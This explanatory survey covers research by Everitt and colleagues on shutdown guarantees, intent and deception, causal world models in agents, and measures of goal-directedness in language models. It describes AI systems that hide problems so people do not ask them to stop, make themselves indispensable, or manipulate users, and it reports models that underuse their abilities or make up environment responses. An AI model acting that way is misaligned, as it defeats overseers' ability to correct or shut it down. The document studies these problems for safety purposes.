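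Removing an agent's incentive to influence its off switch is not enough to give people control of the agent. For example, a chatbot that ignores its effect on whether the user switches it off has no incentive to warn the user of a good reason to switch it off. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) worked out which conditions would guarantee that a shutdown instruction protects the person giving it.

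In their model, the system first takes an action, which may affect whether the human requests shutdown. The system then decides whether to comply. H = 0 means the human requests shutdown, and S = 0 means the system and any systems it has created shut down. U is the human's utility, where 0 is a neutral outcome.

| Condition | Definition | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | The probability of S = 0 under do(H = 0) is 1 | The system keeps running after a request to stop |
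| Vigilance | The human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, it has higher expected utility than letting the system proceed | The system hides a problem, so the human does not ask it to stop |
| Caution | The expected value of U after a shutdown is at least 0 | The system makes itself indispensable, so shutting it down does harm |

Together these conditions guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least 0. If, given what the human knows, letting the system proceed is worse than shutting it down, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient system stops. Otherwise, letting it proceed is at least as good as shutting it down. On average, then, the human does at least as well as if the system always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down gives an expected utility of at least 0.

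A system can benefit people without being under their control. Suppose half of a chatbot's users gain 1 unit of benefit from a conversation and the other half lose 1. A chatbot that lets users judge for themselves and stops when asked gives them 1/2 on average. A second chatbot tricks all its users into asking for the opposite of what would benefit them, then does the opposite of what they ask. It also gives them 1/2 on average. But if the users came to care only about being obeyed, the second chatbot would fail them every time.

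Carey and Everitt proved that obedience and vigilance prevent this kind of failure. Even if the human's values and instructions change, a human who stays vigilant does at least as well as they would if the system shut down. The system can still manipulate people if it makes up for it with benefits. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human would let it continue because the overall result is good.

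The result is hard to use mainly because the definitions of vigilance and caution depend on the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt pointed out that designers who had that function could build a system to maximise it, and would have much less need for instructions. The theorem therefore sets a goal for designers without giving them a practical way to reach it. Carey and Everitt suggested having AI advisers debate the merits of a plan, and penalising large or irreversible effects. They expected existing methods to fall short in some cases, because the guarantee requires vigilance with probability 1.

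### Intent and deception

The definitions of manipulation and deception both depend on intent. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), which Everitt co-wrote, defines an agent as intending an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make that action just as good as the one it chose. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy it. The test for intent on the diagram is the same as the one for an instrumental control incentive.

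Ward and colleagues tried this on the language model GPT-4 by stating in the prompt that an outcome was guaranteed and checking whether the answer changed. When a user described a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical attention. In another test, they gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana". It stopped trying once the user had said the word, but continued if the user said "apple".

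A third case gave a doubtful result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, this implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggested instead that naming the explosive may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was, or shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. A sentence in a prompt can change more than the one outcome it is supposed to fix, so a changed answer is weak evidence of intent. The demonstrations also used only a few prompts and were not a systematic measurement.

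*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) illustrates the definition of deception, which refers only to behaviour, with a defender that is usually strong but sometimes weak. The defender always stands its ground, so the attacker believes the defender is strong and stays away. When the defender is weak, it deceives the attacker, because it intends the attacker to stay away and does not believe that it is strong.

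Later experiments show how hard it is to infer a model's own goal from its behaviour. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), language models' preferences depended on what the recipient knew and on the persona and objectives in the prompt. But a profit-maximising persona increased concealment even when concealment worked against its stated objective. The experiments did not identify a deceptive objective of the model's own.

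### Objections to the agent test

In a long online critique of *Discovering Agents* (2022), Roman Leventov argued that the paper did not provide a valid method for discovering agents from data. He said that a mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can intervene on it separately from the variable it governs. When another reader asked about the resources the method would require, Everitt answered that the work's main value was conceptual clarification. Whether practical algorithms existed was "almost irrelevant", which he summed up as "Causality > Causal inference". The reply was that the paper had repeatedly referred to empirical data and real systems. Everitt agreed that he had worded the point slightly too strongly, and said it was important that people could run the experiments in principle, because this grounded their thinking even when they could not run them in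 practice. The paper's conclusion made a similar qualification, that the process works "in principle and under some assumptions".

Everitt's defence works for systems that people already understand. In the recommender and actor-critic examples, people could tell which diagram was right by imagining the system being retrained. With a large network whose reactions nobody can predict, someone would have to run the experiment. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which the 2022 paper inspired, describes the algorithm as theoretical and not applicable in practice.

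Carey, a collaborator of Everitt's, asked how anyone could divide a physical system into ordinary variables and mechanisms. For example, Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant goes into battle because it wants to save its queen. Carey doubted that such questions had objective answers, and thought the definition mainly showed how hard it is to identify agents. Everitt replied that a repeated game provides a natural division, because a change in one round affects an ordinary variable, while a change that lasts across all rounds affects a mechanism. He added that a reflex, like a thermostat, gets its agency from the process that produced it.

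The reply suits reinforcement learning, where a system plays many rounds and adjusts between them, but it doesn't settle the general question. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* says that the paper doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism. It gives an example with the same structure as the mouse example, in which the algorithm finds an agent only if the modeller includes mechanism nodes.

Dalcy, another reader, found the paper enlightening but noted that it had no learning dynamics. It assumes that every agent switches to its new optimal policy as soon as a mechanism changes, whereas real systems take time to adapt and may do so in more than one way. Dalcy imagined a language model that has finished training and acts in a simulated world with its weights fixed. Someone lowers the gravity, and the model notices, reasons about it and changes how it moves. It seems clearly to be an agent.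 The paper's definition can count it as one if the modeller treats its reasoning as the mechanism that sets its policy, but then the result depends on the modeller's choice. MacDermott and colleagues had suggested measuring how fast a system adapts by making changes that last for different lengths of time. That would address part of the problem, but they did not develop it into a formal theory.

The result also depends on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that if a modeller leaves out the true utility, the procedure will label the causes of that utility as utilities instead. MacDermott and colleagues accepted that agency is relative to the variables in the model. A man with a broken sprinkler can still walk around his garden, but he has no agency in a model that includes only the sprinkler and the lawn.

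This is harmless when everyone agrees on the relevant variables, but sometimes there is no obvious choice. Dalcy gave the example of a model of the video game Minecraft with one variable for each location in its world. Agents move between locations, so no single variable represents an agent. Everitt expected that merging variables could change the number of agents in a model but not whether it contains any agency, though he had no results to support this. Without such a result, a finding that a system contains no agent applies only to the variables the modeller chose.

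## Tests against trained systems, 2024–2026

Engineers do not build neural networks from causal graphs, and a trained network may contain nothing that resembles one. It was therefore unclear how far definitions of incentive, intent and control based on such graphs applied to real systems. Starting in 2024, Everitt and his collaborators proved that sufficiently capable agents must have learned a model of their environment, whatever their design or training. They also began to measure how fully language models pursue the goals people give them.

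### A causal model hidden in an agent's choices

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that any agent that makes good enough decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. For example, suppose a doctor moves to a ward where every patient has already taken a certain drug. To make good decisions straight away, without experimenting on the patients, the doctor must know how the drug affects diseases and how those diseases are related to symptoms.

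The changes in the theorem are interventions on the environment's variables, such as fixing a variable or adding a constant to it, and random mixtures of such interventions. The agent knows which change has occurred and must respond without retraining. If its regret (the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy) is zero under every such change, its choices reveal the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that affect its utility, including variables it never observes.

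Suppose an agent predicts whether a security company will call a customer, and scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. An experimenter who can see only the agent's predictions wants to know how the burglar alarm affects the call. When someone switches the alarm on, the agent predicts a call. The experimenter can infer that a call is more likely than not, but can't infer its exact probability p.

To find p, the experimenter uses a lottery whose odds the agent knows. With probability q, someone switches the alarm on and the company reacts as usual. Otherwise, someone blocks the call. The chance of a call is q × p, so an optimal agent starts predicting a call when q × p reaches 0.5. If the agent starts at q = 0.625, then p = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. A similar lottery with the alarm off might give a probability of 0.1. Since forcing the alarm on or off changes the chance of a call, the alarm must influence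 the call.

An imperfect agent's behaviour gives a less exact estimate of p. With a regret of up to 0.04, the agent could change its prediction anywhere between q = 0.6 and q = 0.65, which places p between about 0.77 and 0.83. Richens and Everitt proved that for small regret, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret. Weak causal links may be missing from the recovered graph. They also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

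The theorem fails in a few finely tuned environments, for example where a variable changes how widely the utility varies but not its average. More importantly, it applies only when the agent's decision does not affect the environment variables that determine its utility. The theorem therefore covers classifiers and other predictors, but not a robot that moves objects around. Richens and Everitt adopted this restriction mainly to simplify the proofs, and expected that later work could remove it.

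The recovery procedure was tested on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a two-way decision and two hidden variables. The data were synthetic, so the experiment tested the procedure and not any deployed system.

Richens and Everitt argued that a sufficiently robust agent must already have learned a causal model, and that people could extract it. This offered a reply to people who doubted that causal safety methods were practical because causal models are hard to obtain. Richens and Everitt did not claim that training always produces such an agent. If the training data cannot show whether X causes Y or Y causes X, the agent cannot learn which is true and will fail under some changes.

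### Carey's doubts

Carey noted in the 2024 thesis that only a handful of practical experiments had followed from the incentive concepts. One likely reason was that the concepts take a lot of knowledge to apply. To give a recommender a path-specific objective, for example, designers need either the recommender's own causal model of how it manipulates users, or data on how users' preferences would develop naturally. Most leading AI systems did not use causal models, and data on users can be expensive.

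Carey thought the 2024 theorem might be of limited help. Real systems cannot respond well to every possible change, so they do not always have the causal model the theorem describes. The causal information they do contain is often spread across thousands or millions of weights, where designers cannot easily read or modify it. Even if designers could use that information to remove an incentive, the safer system might perform worse than the original.

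The incentive concepts are also limited because a graph does not show how strong an incentive is. Designers would have to measure its strength separately, by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened to the same person under a different decision.

Suppose half of a recommender's users would become extreme if shown a provocative post, and half would if shown a balanced one. The choice of post may make no difference to anyone, or each user may become extreme after one post but not the other. Experiments that show each user only one post cannot distinguish these cases. The 2024 theorem implies that an agent knows the effects of interventions, but not that it knows what would have happened to a particular person if it had acted differently.

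Carey recommended starting from safety problems such as controllability, and using incentive concepts where they help. Carey also suggested testing whether advanced systems have causal models, and looking for ways to extract them.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, including Everitt, 2025) drops the earlier exclusion of agents that affect their environment. It covers agents that receive a goal and act over many steps to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's failure rate δ limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.5, for instance, it is at least half as likely as the best agent to achieve any of these goals.

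The world model in this theorem gives the probability P that an action in one state leads to another state. One can estimate each such probability from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, if δ = 0.5, n = 101 and P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1. Raising n to 401 halves this to 0.05. An agent that can achieve long sequences of goals must therefore have learned an accurate model, even if it often fails. Rare events are an exception. With P = 0.01, δ = 0.5 and n = 101, the limit on the error is about 0.02, which is larger than the probability, so the agent may not have learned that the event can happen.

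To extract the model, an overseer gives the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a robot must push a sticking door 100 times and commit to one of two goals, either that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. When r is small, a competent robot chooses "more than r". If it switches to "at most r" at about r = 30, the overseer can infer that the door opens on roughly 30% of pushes.

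This method needs goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is optimal only for immediate outcomes, its choices reveal nothing about the exact probabilities. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work.

A simplified version of the method was tested in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents with more training experience could achieve longer sequences of goals, and the models extracted from them were more accurate. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the goal sequence, as in the theorem. This held even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about the failure rate. The method may therefore work on agents that are only competent on average, although 20 states is very few compared with a real environment.

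The 2025 theorem answers some of Carey's doubts. The method uses only the agent's choices, so an overseer does not need to read its weights. The agent does not need to cope with every change to its environment, and the proof requires competence on only n fairly simple goals. But the overseer must be able to give the agent these goals and observe its responses, and Richens and colleagues left scalable methods for future work. They did not address the possible loss of performance in safer systems.

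The extracted model also contains less causal information than the one in the 2024 theorem. Suppose a barometer needle and the air pressure change in the same time step. An agent can plan for many goals by predicting both, without knowing which causes the other. If someone glues the needle in place, the agent needs to know that the needle does not control the pressure. Richens and colleagues concluded that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. The strength of an incentive depends on comparisons between actual and hypothetical outcomes, which neither theorem provides.

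Another limitation, which matters for oversight, is that the method recovers how the environment actually works, to within the error limit, but does not show what the agent believes or whether it uses a model to plan. If the agent is also assumed to act almost optimally according to its own model, the same method recovers the agent's beliefs instead.

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent observes the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the conclusion to agents that observe only part of it. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) also draws on this line of work and presents theorems about what robust decision-making under uncertainty requires.

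### Predicting an agent in a new environment

Overseers often have to judge a system from its behaviour in a single environment, without being able to test it under many changes or give it many goals. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out what overseers can infer from that behaviour. It assumes that the agent acts optimally according to a causal world model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the environment where it was observed.

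In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. The outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure, which is naturally in a certain state for 40% of patients. On average, A gives a good outcome in 40% of cases and B in 60%. Doctors want to use the AI for patients taking a second drug that always puts blood pressure in that state.

The existing data do not show how the other 60% of patients would respond to either treatment in that state. Bellot and colleagues constructed two causal models that fit the data equally well:

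| Chance of a good outcome with the second drug | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 20% | 80% |
| Second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model would choose B, and an AI with the second would choose A. Nobody can tell from the data which model the AI has learned. The data limit the advantage it could expect from B over A to between −40 and +80 percentage points, so it could still choose either treatment.

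Bellot and colleagues found the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision by an AI in a new situation. The observer is more likely to succeed if that situation was already common in the original environment. They also proved that an observer cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an AI believes its decisions are fair or harmful.

This is consistent with the two world-model theorems, which assume that an observer can see how the agent responds to many changes or goals. But it means that good behaviour in one set of tests may not determine how an agent behaves elsewhere, even if the agent is perfectly rational. Bellot and colleagues saw this as a reason to design or infer a system's world model instead of relying on observed behaviour.

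### Measuring goal-directedness

A world model does not show how strongly a system pursues a goal. The test in *Discovering Agents* had given only a yes-or-no answer on whether a system is an agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, which Everitt also co-wrote, replaced it with a score based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. The score compares two predictions of a system's actions. One assumes that the system pursues a certain goal with some level of competence, and the other assumes that it acts at random:

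score = E[log(probability predicted from the goal) − log(probability from random choice)]

The calculation uses the level of competence that gives the best prediction. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The first term averages −0.50 and the second −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always moves away from it, because the goal predicts both behaviours equally well. The score is zero for any goal the system cannot influence.

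Everitt and his co-authors tested the measure in a small grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent's actions more random. It also fell as they enlarged the goal area, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. When they instead had the computer search for the goal that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed high as the area grew, because the agent always headed for the nearest part of it.

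The measure is difficult to apply to language models. Computing it may take too long for large systems, and it requires running different policies in the system's environment. The result also depends on which variables the researcher considers. If the set of possible goals is flexible enough, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score, because one of those goals is to produce exactly those actions. Scoring a language model against its own text would therefore reveal little.

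Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, used a different measure. A model can fail at a task because it lacks ability or because it does not fully use the ability it has, so they measured

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means that a model fully uses its abilities, even if it does the task badly. For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, and the model measures blocks well enough to reach 18 cm. If it builds a tower of 16.5 cm, it scores 0.5.

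There were four tasks, each with three, four or five simulated blocks:

| Task | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure blocks with an inaccurate tool, then build the tallest two-block tower |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers of similar height |
| Plan and execute | Plan and build the two towers despite random errors and distracting text |
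| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights in advance |

Everitt and colleagues measured each model's capabilities by testing it separately on the parts of each task, such as estimating the height of one block. They then simulated how well the model would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had in the separate tests. They ran each test 30 times for each number of blocks, in March and April 2025, on two models from Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku), three from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo) and three from Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash).

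Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they appeared to fall somewhat short on the two tasks that required measuring. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

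The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed. Everitt and colleagues also checked whether the models did worse on larger tasks only because those tasks had more text. The Gemini models generally did better when led through the parts of a task one at a time in a single conversation than when given the whole task, so the length of the text did not fully explain the drop.

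All the tasks involved stacking blocks, and the models are now old. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models, but could not evaluate them systematically because they often made up the environment's responses. A model may score low simply because training taught it to keep its answers short. More importantly for safety, the score concerns only the goal in the prompt, so it cannot detect a different goal that a model acquired in training. Calculating the score does not require a causal graph, so the results do not test whether such graphs correctly predict a network's incentives.

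### Whether goal-directedness is measurable

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Researchers who study behaviour have to look for objectives that nobody has specified, while those who look inside a model have trouble deciding what counts as a goal. The paper proposes studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of several interacting agents.

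The 2024 measure is partly consistent with this criticism, since its score depends on the chosen variables and a low score does not prove that a system has no goal. For the 2025 measure, researchers give the model a goal, which avoids the problem of unspecified objectives. The result still depends on how they divide the task into parts, and a model that appears fully goal-directed under one division may not under another.

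*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites the 2025 measure and also raises the concern that a lack of ability can look like a lack of motivation. The researchers first tested a language model agent's abilities, then changed its environment in controlled ways. The agent's behaviour was robust when they transformed a task without making it harder, and when the agent had to achieve an intermediate goal first. But irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. They also examined the model's internal activity before and after it reasoned about a task, to test whether they could decode information about its goal.
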